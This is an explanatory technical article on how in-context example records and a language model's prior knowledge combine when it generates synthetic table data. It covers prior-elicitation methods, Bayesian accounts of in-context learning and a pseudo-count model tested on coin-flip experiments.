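# How far in-context examples override a language model's prior knowledge when it generates structured data

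## Prior knowledge, examples and the data a model generates

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text. It can generate structured data, such as table rows or records in JSON (a text format that pairs names with values), because such data can be written as text. The values it generates depend partly on its training text, which contains a lot of information about which jobs are common and what they pay. They also depend on the prompt, the input a user supplies, which may include a few dozen real rows as a pattern to follow. These two sources often disagree. For example, a town may have more welders than lawyers, unlike the working population that web pages describe. A user who wants more rows for that town needs the examples to outweigh what the model would otherwise write.

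A *record* is one generated item with a fixed set of *fields*, such as age, occupation and income. In a table, each record is a row and each field is a column. An *in-context example* is a record that the user places in the prompt for the model to learn from without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *k* is the number of in-context examples.

### Why people generate tables from prompts

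Real tables are often too small to train other software on, or too sensitive to share. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) point to healthcare, finance and criminal justice, where privacy rules and the cost of labelling by hand leave developers short of data. Synthetic records can make up for this shortage if they resemble the real ones.

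The survey *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* (2024) traces the use of text-predicting models for generating tables back to GReaT, a method that Borisov, Seßler and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (2022). They turned each row of a table into a sentence of the form "Age is 39, Occupation is Adm-clerical", shuffled the order of the fields, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. Fine-tuning is further training and, unlike in-context examples, it changes the model's weights. They then trained a classifier to tell generated records from real ones, where an accuracy of 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. Averaged over six datasets, the classifier was right about 70 percent of the time with GReaT and roughly 90 percent of the time with three older methods.

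Prior knowledge already affected the quality of the generated data in that work. When Borisov and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 without its earlier training on ordinary text, the classifier could tell its census records from real ones with 99 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the model that had that training. On a very small table of travel customers, however, the model without that training produced the more convincing records.

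Fine-tuning requires a training run for each new table and enough rows to train on. With prompting, the user only has to paste the available records into the prompt and ask for more. Recasens and colleagues worked with 20 to 100 examples, and in one set of experiments expanded 80 records into 5,000. They used four open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on whole-table generation comes from models in that range.

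### How a model writes a record

A typical prompt, such as the one Recasens and colleagues used, has four parts. The first is a line that assigns the task of generating synthetic data. The second is the example records, in JSON. The third is a schema, which lists the field names in order and the type of value each takes. The fourth is an instruction to return a given number of new records and nothing else. A returned record might be {"age": 39, "occupation": "Adm-clerical", "income": "<=50K"}.

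The model writes this text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a character from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far; the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole text *w₁ … wₙ* is therefore a product:

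p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For most tokens in a record the schema leaves little freedom, since after the age there must come a comma and then the word "occupation". The real choices fall where the values go, so the product can be regrouped by field:

p(record | prompt) = p(age | prompt) × p(occupation | age, prompt) × p(income | age, occupation, prompt)

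Field names and example records both affect the output by changing the model's next-token probabilities. Generation includes no step that counts how many example records list a sales job or fits a curve to the ages, which are strings of digits. The output matches the frequencies in the examples only if the next-token probabilities happen to shift by the right amount.

A model that writes values in pieces can also join the start of one valid category to the end of another. Borisov and colleagues found that their model occasionally produced occupations such as "Adm-managerial". Malformed records of all kinds made up less than 1 percent of its output, and a simple check can discard them.

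A single record gives almost no information about the model's probabilities, so researchers generate many records and count how often each value appears. Recasens and colleagues generated 5,000 records for each setting. If the records are independent, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 records. Their records are only approximately independent, because each call to the model returned two records and the model generated the second with the first in its context.

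### Four distributions and a distance

The usual test table is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Its occupation field has 14 values, and its income field shows only whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a user wants more records like those of one town, with age, occupation and income. For simplicity, the town has only three occupations. The figures below are invented.

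| Occupation | Prior | Prompt distribution | Output distribution | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prof-specialty | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Sales | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Craft-repair | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The *prior* is the distribution the model produces when k is zero, so that the prompt contains the instruction and field names but no examples. The *prompt distribution* gives the frequencies among the in-context examples. When k = 20, for instance, ten of the examples are craft workers. Users control this distribution, and some methods choose the examples deliberately instead of sampling them at random. The *output distribution* gives the frequencies among many records generated from that kind of prompt, and the *target distribution* gives those in the real population that the records should match. A small set of examples will usually differ somewhat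 from the target distribution, as it does here.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|, over all values v

The prior and the prompt distribution differ by 0.35, 0.05 and 0.40. These differences add up to 0.80, and half of that is the TVD, 0.40. This means that 40 of every 100 records would need a different occupation to turn one distribution into the other. TVD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no value in common.

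By the same calculation, the output is 0.24 from the prior and 0.16 from the prompt distribution, so the examples have moved it a little over halfway from the first to the second. The output is only 0.04 from the target, while the examples are 0.15 from it. The examples were a skewed sample, so the model came closer to the target by following them only partly. A good match to the target is therefore weak evidence that a model follows its examples, because a model whose prior already resembled the target could score well even if the examples had no effect on it. This is a real risk with well-known tables, which may have been in the training text. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) warns that tests of synthetic data rely heavily on a few such datasets.

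Each figure so far concerns a single field. The frequencies of one field's values are its *marginal* distribution, the frequencies of incomes among craft workers only are a *conditional* distribution, and the frequencies of every combination of occupation and income are the *joint* distribution. A model can match every marginal without matching the joint. Suppose half of a population are managers and half are cleaners, and all the managers but none of the cleaners earn over $50,000. A model that generates equal numbers of managers and cleaners, and gives half of each group an income over $50,000, reproduces both marginals exactly. The TVD is then 0 on each field, but 0.5 between the joint distributions.

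Sampling settings can also shift the output. *Temperature* divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer. *Top-p truncation* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as "nucleus sampling" to stop improbable words from leading models into gibberish. In a table, though, the improbable words may be the rare occupations. If each occupation were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the prior above into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a top-p of 0.9 would remove craft workers.

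Users cannot adjust these settings on some current models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, and *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, lists similar limits for most of that company's reasoning models. Researchers can therefore measure such a model's prior only under the provider's settings.

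### Two uses of examples

An example record shows the format, the spelling of "Adm-clerical" and the fact that income takes one of two values. It may also draw out something the model can already do, such as writing a plausible census record. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this use of examples *capability elicitation*. They distinguish it from *in-context steerability*, the ability to use information in the prompt to override the prior and match a new distribution. Using examples to show the model that half of this town works in craft and repair is a case of steering. They found that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) can harm steerability while leaving elicitation intact.

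An experiment by Min and colleagues, described in a post from the Stanford AI Lab, shows how far elicitation alone can go. They gave 12 models prompts of labelled examples for 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell and stayed well above the level without examples. It dropped much further when they swapped the input sentences for unrelated text, or the labels for random English words. The examples evidently helped by indicating the task and what an answer looks like, and the link between input and answer came from the models' training.

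Generated tables may therefore improve from k = 0 to k = 20 only because the model has picked up the format and the kind of population from the examples, without picking up their frequencies. To test whether examples override the prior, researchers need examples that differ from it in their frequencies or in the relations between fields. They then need to check whether the output differs from the prior in the same direction, and by how much.

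### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change with evidence. It starts from a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. A strong prior takes more evidence to shift, and evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis leaves the probabilities unchanged.

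Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something equivalent when they process examples. In their account each training document has a hidden "concept" behind it, which governs what kind of text follows what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt full of examples sets the same problem, and the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its posterior probability:

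p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

An example with two concepts shows how this would work for the town. Under an "office" concept 5 percent of people are craft workers, and under a "trades" concept 55 percent are. Before any examples, the office concept has a weight of 0.9 and the trades concept 0.1, so the expected share of craft workers is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10, as in the table's first column. The prior in the table is this weighted average, whereas the prior in Bayes' rule is the set of weights. A craft worker is 11 times as likely under the trades concept, so one such example raises that concept's weight to 0.55 and the expected share of craft workers to about 0.33. A second raises the share to about 0.52. Further examples of craft workers have little effect, and the expected share cannot exceed 0.55, the share under the trades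 concept.

That ceiling reflects an assumption in the proof by Xie and colleagues, which requires the concept behind the prompt to be among those behind the training data. They also assume that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, and that the examples separate the right concept from every other by more than the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. Under these assumptions, the model's most likely answer converges on the best one as examples accumulate. The guarantee covers only the most likely answer, not how often the model generates each answer, so a model could satisfy it by ranking craft workers first and still generate far too many or too few of them. Their experiments used small networks trained on an artificial dataset built to have hidden concepts.

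The results with random labels fit this theory, since the format and the inputs still indicate the right concept. The Stanford AI Lab post notes a result that fits less well, in which GPT-3 learned an odd mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports almost perfectly, though it is unlikely to have learned such a concept in training. According to the post, a model might combine simpler concepts, such as swapping labels, but the theory does not yet explain unseen tasks.

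A more direct objection concerns the martingale property. Suppose that the order of the records carries no information, and that a model generates a record, adds it to its own prompt and predicts again. The new prediction may differ from the old one, but for a Bayesian learner the two must be equal on average, because the model's own guesses contain no new information about the town. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work that found that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Such a violation rules out exact Bayesian inference, but Bayes' rule might still predict approximately how far a given number of examples will move the output.

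## How to find out what a model generates without examples

To measure how much examples change a model's output, researchers need to know what it would have generated without them. They have estimated this prior by sampling records from a prompt with no examples, reading the model's token probabilities, asking the model to state a distribution, or running a chain of prompts in which each answer supplies the data for the next. These methods can give different results for the same model, partly because a model can describe a distribution correctly and still generate data that doesn't match it.

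### Sampling without examples

The most direct method is to keep the prompt template, delete the example records and generate several thousand records. The frequency of each occupation in the output estimates the prior for that field. Because every record is complete, the same sample also shows how income varies with occupation. The method works with any model that accepts prompts, but it is imprecise for rare values. A value with a prior probability of 1 in 5,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 5,000 independent records.

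Comparing outputs generated with and without examples is complicated because adding 80 records makes the prompt much longer and shows the model how to format and spell the values. If a model writes "nurse" and "software engineer" without examples, but the examples use census labels such as "Prof-specialty", the TVD between the two outputs could be close to 1 even if the mix of jobs is the same.

Recasens and colleagues therefore use a corrected reference distribution, which they build in three steps:

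1. Generate records with k = 0. They call the distribution of these records the anchor prior.
2. Draw k records from that output and put them in the prompt as examples.
3. Generate new records from this prompt, and use their distribution as the reference.

The reference prompt and the test prompt now have the same format and nearly the same length, so a difference between their outputs must come from the examples' content. Recasens and colleagues compare this with contextual calibration, in which Zhao and colleagues gave a model inputs with no content to find out which answers the prompt's structure alone favoured. In their table experiments, Recasens and colleagues changed one field of records the model had generated and measured how far the output moved from the reference.

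The reference can differ from the zero-example prior even when formatting has no effect. In the earlier example, the Bayesian learner assumes that a town is either an "office" town (5 percent craft workers) or a "trades" town (55 percent), and with no examples it expects a share of 0.10. If the prompt contains 20 independent draws from that output, they will usually include about two craft workers. That fits an office town far better than a trades town, so the learner nearly always settles on the office concept. Averaged over many such prompts, the expected share falls to about 0.06, because the learner wrongly treats its own output as evidence that it is looking at one particular kind of town.

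The corrected reference is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of changing the content of k examples. The zero-example sample better shows what a user would get with no examples. A careful study would report both and build a new corrected reference for each value of k.

### Reading token probabilities

Sampling estimates the model's probabilities. A researcher with direct access to them can give the model the prompt and a record that stops just before the occupation, then look up the probability of each possible continuation. These probabilities are exact for that prompt and cover values too rare to appear in a sample.

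The probabilities a model assigns to occupations depend on everything already in the record. If the record starts with an age of 39, the probabilities are for the occupations of 39-year-olds, and the researcher has to average over ages to get the marginal distribution. The model will also assign some probability to text outside the permitted list, such as a different spelling.

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, used token probabilities to find out which way a model expects one field to affect another. They gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on risk of stroke is" and read the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these were 0.12 and 0.03, "positive" would have 0.8 of their combined probability, and the log-odds would be log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. They repeated this with ten wordings and used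 the mean and standard deviation of the ten results as a prior for the effect of age in a regression.

The researchers tested these priors by training regressions on tables from which they had removed part of the population, such as stroke patients over 32. Across 15 tables, the priors recovered an average of 42 percent of the accuracy lost through the missing data. The models evidently held useful information about how the fields were related, which the researchers obtained without generating any text.

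The readings were sensitive to wording. When Rezaeimanesh and colleagues put a sentence of relevant background before each question, for example that arteries stiffen with age, the mean AUC over four tables fell from 0.714 to 0.662. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. It fell by 0.115 on heart failure and 0.133 on blood donation, but rose slightly on *Adult* and stroke. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suggest that the added context steers the model towards composing an answer and away from the associations they wanted to read.

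AUC measures how well a prior predicts real outcomes, so a lower score does not prove that the reading became a worse guide to what the model would generate. But the experiment shows that one true, relevant sentence can change the reading substantially. The AUC on *Adult* also ranged from 0.636 to 0.767 across different descriptions of the same fields. Token probabilities used to predict a model's output should therefore come from the exact prompt that will generate the records.

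A field's value frequencies are closer to what Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, set out to measure. They looked for the preference that a model shows across many prompts, none of which favours any answer. For each prompt they took the logarithm of each answer's probability relative to one reference answer. They then fitted a single distribution to all the prompts together. When the prompts contain no evidence, their formula reduces to something close to an average:

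u = (y₁ + … + yₘ) / (m + c)

Here yᵢ is the log-ratio from prompt i, m is the number of prompts, and c is a constant that pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities and matters less as m grows.

Cheng and colleagues gave small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Because the strings were random, no answer was better than any other, yet every model gave some shifts clearly higher probability. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, concentrated its probability on a single shift, which the researchers think might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B, from Meta, spread its probability more widely. The approach suits tasks with a short, fixed list of possible answers, and the researchers warn that longer or messier sets of answers may not reduce to such a list.

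The main practical limit is access to the model's token probabilities. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues note that their method may not work with closed commercial models, whose interfaces often don't provide these probabilities. Some interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which may be enough for an income field with two values but would leave out most values in a field with hundreds.

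### Asking the model to state its prior

A third approach is to ask the model for the distribution itself. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) asked a Gemini model to describe a coin's likely bias as a Beta distribution, a standard two-parameter distribution for proportions. When told that the coin was believed to be fair, with some confidence, the model returned Beta(5, 5).

Such an answer gives both the centre of the prior and its strength. Beta(5, 5) has the same weight as ten imaginary flips, five of them heads, so its *pseudo-count* is 10. After 8 heads and 2 tails in real flips, Bayes' rule gives Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 0.65, halfway between the prior's 0.5 and the observed 0.8. Beta(500, 500) also has a mean of 0.5, but the same ten flips would move its mean only to 0.503. Sampling without examples cannot distinguish these two priors, because both produce heads and tails equally often.

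A stated prior is useful here only if it matches the one that governs the language model's output. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi tested this with medical tables and linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each field by a coefficient and adding the results. They first asked the language model for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient, using 100 rephrasings of the task, and combined the answers into one distribution.

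The researchers then worked out which coefficients the model used when it made predictions itself. They told GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 invented patients. They fitted a linear model to those 25 predictions to get one set of implied coefficients. They did this five times for each of the 100 task descriptions and used the resulting distribution of coefficients as the in-context prior. To get the in-context posterior, they repeated the procedure with real labelled examples in the prompt.

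The stated and in-context priors differed on all five medical tables. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The in-context coefficients were often centred near zero, as if the fields had little bearing on the outcome. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when predicting.

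To test for Bayesian updating, they used Bayes' rule to update the in-context prior with 25 real examples, then compared the result with the in-context posterior. The two agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, the model's predictions with examples were too far from linear for a reliable comparison. The infection data was private, so the researchers could not put it in a prompt. The evidence on whether the model updates by Bayes' rule therefore comes from only two datasets and an old model.

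Later work found a similar gap in simpler tasks between what a model states and what it generates. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model usually identifies such distributions correctly when asked, yet it gave heads a probability of 0.678. Because the error was in the token probabilities, sampling and reading the probabilities directly would agree here, and both would differ from the model's statement.

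In that test the prompt specified the distribution, so the failure was in following instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) bears more directly on priors, because the prompt did not supply the answer. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions that had already been put to real people in surveys. When GPT-4o described the distribution of public answers in one call, the average TVD from the survey results was 0.22. When it answered separately as each of 100 imaginary respondents, the TVD for the combined answers was 0.46.

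The stated distribution was therefore the better guide to the public, but it poorly predicted what the model generated. Researchers should not rely on stated percentages to find out what records the model will write, though asking for them might be a good way to learn what the town is like.

Stated priors also have weaknesses as descriptions of the world. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the more specific priors suggested by chat models were often too confident. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models' stated 95 percent intervals contained from 10 to 100 percent of the true coefficients, depending on the case.

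Asking repeatedly does not solve the problem. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of different answers, whether the answers came from the same prompt, from paraphrases or from the two companies' models. In their test with the Gemini model, averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Rephrasing a prompt a hundred times can therefore show how much the answers vary with wording, but it does not produce a hundred independent estimates.

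Much of the shared error arose because the researchers wanted the effect of each field with the others held fixed, while the models tended to output its overall association with the outcome. For example, large houses have more rooms and cost more, so price rises with the number of rooms even if an extra room adds little to the price of a house of a given size.

Field names supplied most of the information. When Zou and Liu replaced them with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time. *Prior weight*, the share of a prediction due to prior knowledge, is meant to show how much the names still matter once the prompt contains examples.

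### Iterated in-context learning

The fourth method comes from psychology, where researchers used it to study people's expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Griffiths and Kalish (2007) with the proof behind it. In their proof, each Bayesian learner in a chain draws a conclusion from data and then produces data for the next learner. In the long run, the distribution of conclusions matches the learners' shared prior, whatever data started the chain.

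Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied iterated learning to a language model. At each step, the model receives some data and proposes a hypothesis to explain it. The researchers then sample new data from that hypothesis for the next prompt. Each prompt contains only the latest data, so the model has no record of earlier steps.

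The two kinds of town show why this should work. Suppose a Bayesian responder receives one record and names the kind of town it came from, choosing at random in proportion to the posterior probabilities. The responder answers "trades" with probability 0.55 if the record describes a craft worker, as calculated earlier, and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't. The researcher then draws a new record from the kind of town the responder named.

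After an answer of "trades", the next record is a craft worker with probability 0.55, so the chance that the next answer is also "trades" is:

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.325

After an answer of "office", the chance that the next answer is "trades" is:

0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.075

The table follows the probability of answering "trades" in two chains with opposite starting points.

| Step | Chain that starts with "trades" | Chain that starts with "office" |
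|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Both approach 0.10, the prior probability of a trades town, because each step removes three quarters of the remaining distance. More generally, write h for a hypothesis, h′ for the next one and d for the data. If h already follows the prior, the data it generates have their overall probability p(d), and the next answer follows

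Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′), over all possible data d

which is the prior again. The argument needs the responder to sample from its posterior. It also needs the researchers to generate the data by the same process that the responder assumes.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task with GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and GPT-4 predicted how long he would live. The researchers then drew the next age at random between 1 and that prediction. In another, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. That number set the bias of the coin for the next ten flips. The researchers estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two steps. They estimated that the chains for films' box-office takings settled after 11, which left only one more step to confirm it.

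The resulting priors looked similar to those psychologists had obtained from people. The researchers also checked whether the priors could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the elicited prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated every possibility as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the average error was slightly larger with the elicited prior. The chains captured GPT-4's prior to some extent, but this check gives only modest support for the priors they produced.

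In the coin experiment, most chains ended near 0 or 100 percent heads, as though GPT-4 expected nearly every coin to be completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a responder with no such expectation would produce the same pattern. If the responder always repeats the observed proportion, 3 heads in 10 flips leads to a prediction of 30 in 100. The next ten flips might contain 2 heads or 5, so the chain drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a coin that always lands heads produces only heads, and the same is true of tails.

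The average number of heads stays the same along such a chain, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30 percent of the time and at all tails 70 percent of the time. These percentages come from the starting value and contain no information about a prior. Cui and Yu therefore propose running the chains from several starting values. If the final distribution depends on the starting value, the responder is not sampling from a posterior.

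Cui and Yu tried this with six models. GPT-4o mini failed the coin test, and its results closely matched the formula for a responder that copies the observed proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave consistent results from every starting point. The two Claude models' results centred on a fair coin and Llama's favoured fewer heads, so none of the three reproduced the pile-up at both extremes. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so either explanation could still account for its coin result.

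A chain can pass the test without having found a prior. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every starting point. Cui and Yu traced this to the model's tendency not to predict zero heads, which made all heads the only value a chain could not leave.

All six models passed the lifespan test, but a model that always gave the same answer to the same question could pass it too. Suppose it answered 78 for any man under 70 and added ten years for anyone older. Its chains would soon stop depending on their starting ages, and the results would show its typical guess but little about how widely it expected lifespans to vary. This possibility is realistic. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 50 times for each imaginary respondent, and it gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the question-respondent pairs.

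### Which method suits which field

For a categorical field with few values, such as income band or the 14 occupations in *Adult*, token probabilities are the best choice if the model provides them. Researchers should read them from the actual generation prompt and average over the fields that come earlier in the record. If the model doesn't provide them, researchers can sample several thousand records, which is less precise. If the next step is to add examples, they should include the corrected reference with either measurement. They have to measure the strength of the prior separately, by adding examples and seeing how many it takes to change the output.

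Sampling is usually the better method for a numerical field. A model writes a five-digit income as a string of tokens, so reading the probability of every possible income would take far too many steps. Reading the probabilities is more manageable for ages, since there are only about a hundred. Iterated chains suit quantities with an obvious way to generate new data from an answer, as with lifespan and current age, but most table columns have no such process. Researchers who use these chains need to vary the starting values and check that the model's answers vary too. A stated mean can serve as a rough check on the centre of the distribution, but a stated spread is not very reliable.

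To measure a relation between fields, the researcher needs complete records, which can be used to calculate, for example, the share of high incomes within each occupation. The examples for the corrected reference should also be complete records, since shuffling each column separately would destroy the relation. With token access, it is quicker to fix the occupation in a half-written record and read the probabilities for income, as long as income comes later in the field order. The "positive" and "negative" readings of Rezaeimanesh and colleagues show the direction of a relation and roughly how strong it is, but they do not show what share of sales workers in the generated table will earn more than $50,000.

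## How repeated observations shift the output: coin flips and number draws

Treating the prior as a set of imaginary examples gives a simple way to predict how far real examples will shift a model's output. In the previous section's coin example, a Beta(5, 5) prior had the same weight as ten imaginary flips. The same arithmetic applies to any value of a categorical field. Coin flips and random numbers are good tests of this method because the researcher knows the true distribution and the prompt contains little else that could affect the answer.

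### The pseudo-count model

Suppose a model gives an occupation probability p without examples, and its prior is worth A imaginary examples. A is the pseudo-count, and Ap of the imaginary examples show that occupation. The prompt adds k real examples, of which m show it. The predicted output probability, q, is the occupation's share of the combined pool:

q = (Ap + m) / (A + k)

Bayes' rule leads to the same formula. If the learner's prior is a Beta distribution with parameters Ap and A(1 − p), updating on the examples gives Beta(Ap + m, A(1 − p) + k − m), whose mean is q. For a field with more than two values, the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several outcomes, gives the same formula for each value, with a single A for the whole field.

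Writing f for m/k, the occupation's share among the real examples, splits the formula into two parts:

q = [A / (A + k)] × p + [k / (A + k)] × f

The output is therefore a weighted average of the prior and the prompt distribution, with weight k/(A + k) on the prompt distribution. If k is fixed, the output should move by k/(A + k) for each unit of change in the prompt distribution. Studies of tables measure this ratio as the propagation slope.

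In a hypothetical example, a model gives an occupation a probability of 10 percent, its prior counts as much as 20 examples, and 60 percent of the real examples show the occupation.

| k | Weight on the examples | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 180 | 0.90 | 55% |

The output is halfway to the prompt distribution when k equals A, and 90 percent of the way when k equals 9A. The first 20 examples move the output by 25 points, while the 100 examples between k = 80 and k = 180 move it by only 5.

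### Estimating A from outputs

Rearranging the formula gives A in terms of quantities that a researcher can measure:

A = k (f − q) / (q − p)

In the invented case, an output of 35 percent at k = 20 gives A = 20 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 20, and an output of 50 percent at k = 80 gives A = 80 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 20. The estimates agree, as the pseudo-count model predicts. If the output at k = 80 were only 40 percent, the second estimate would be 53, and no single pseudo-count would describe both results. A researcher can therefore test the pseudo-count model by estimating A at several values of k and for several values of the same field. In the town from the first section, the shares of all three occupations moved 60 percent of the way from the prior to the prompt distribution at k = 20, which gives an A of about 13 for each. The estimates would disagree for a learner choosing between two hypotheses, since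 a few decisive examples can switch it from one to the other.

The estimate is most precise when k is close to A. At k = 20 with an output near 35 percent, the standard error of A is about 1 with 5,000 independent records and about 8 with 100. The examples also have to differ clearly from the prior, because the formula divides by how far the output has moved.

Measuring p without any examples can also distort the estimate, because the first example shows the model the format as well as an observation. Researchers can use the corrected reference described earlier as the baseline, or leave out k = 0 and fit p and A together to the outputs at several larger values of k.

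Another way to find the strength of a prior is to let the model generate long sequences. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a small transformer on flips of coins whose biases were drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They had it generate many long runs of flips from an empty prompt and recorded the share of heads in each run. The shares were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, matching the Beta(1, 1) prior in the training data. When the prompt contained 32 flips with 5 heads, the shares closely followed Beta(6, 28), the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

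For a Beta prior, the variance of these long-run shares is p(1 − p)/(A + 1), so A can be calculated from their spread without real examples in the prompt. The method assumes that a model's own output doesn't systematically change its later predictions. That was approximately true of this purpose-built network but is less safe to assume for general language models.

### How language models respond to coin flips

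In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested the pseudo-count model on open language models of up to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They averaged the results across 50 wordings of the sentence.

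Every model favoured heads. The researchers then told the models how biased the coin was, in sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The base models, which had no instruction tuning, mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, regardless of the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when they were told that the coin always or never landed on heads.

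Example flips had much more effect. When the prompt listed earlier flips of the same coin, as few as three brought the predictions considerably closer to the true bias. This suggests a small pseudo-count A. If a model started at 70 percent heads, three tails would lower its prediction to 61 percent with an A of 20, but to 28 percent with an A of 2. Part of the improvement may have come from the change in format, though.

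Gupta and colleagues conclude that example flips outweigh a stated bias. Their evidence comes mostly from testing the two separately, where example flips shifted the model's output and stating a bias barely did. A direct test would use prompts that state one bias but show flips from a coin with a different bias.

Even after 100 flips, the predictions did not fully match the coin's bias. A small pseudo-count cannot explain this gap, since a prior worth 3 flips would have a weight of only 3 percent by then. Model size made little difference to it across the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often further from the true bias than smaller ones.

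The researchers found a better fit by giving older flips less weight. In their modified formula, each new flip multiplies the existing counts by a discount factor γ and then adds 1 to the count for heads or tails. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary pseudo-count model. With a lower γ, the total weight of past flips can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), however long the prompt is. The researchers estimated a γ of 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which limits the total weight to that of about eight flips. Estimates for other models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.31, the latest flip alone would have more than two thirds of the weight.

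Such heavy discounting could explain the remaining error at 100 flips. A prediction based on about eight flips' worth of evidence swings with the latest results. For a fair coin and a γ of 0.88, the standard deviation of these swings is about 13 percentage points. The average TVD counts every swing as an error, even if the predictions are right on average, so it cannot distinguish a model with a strong prior from one that relies too much on the last few examples.

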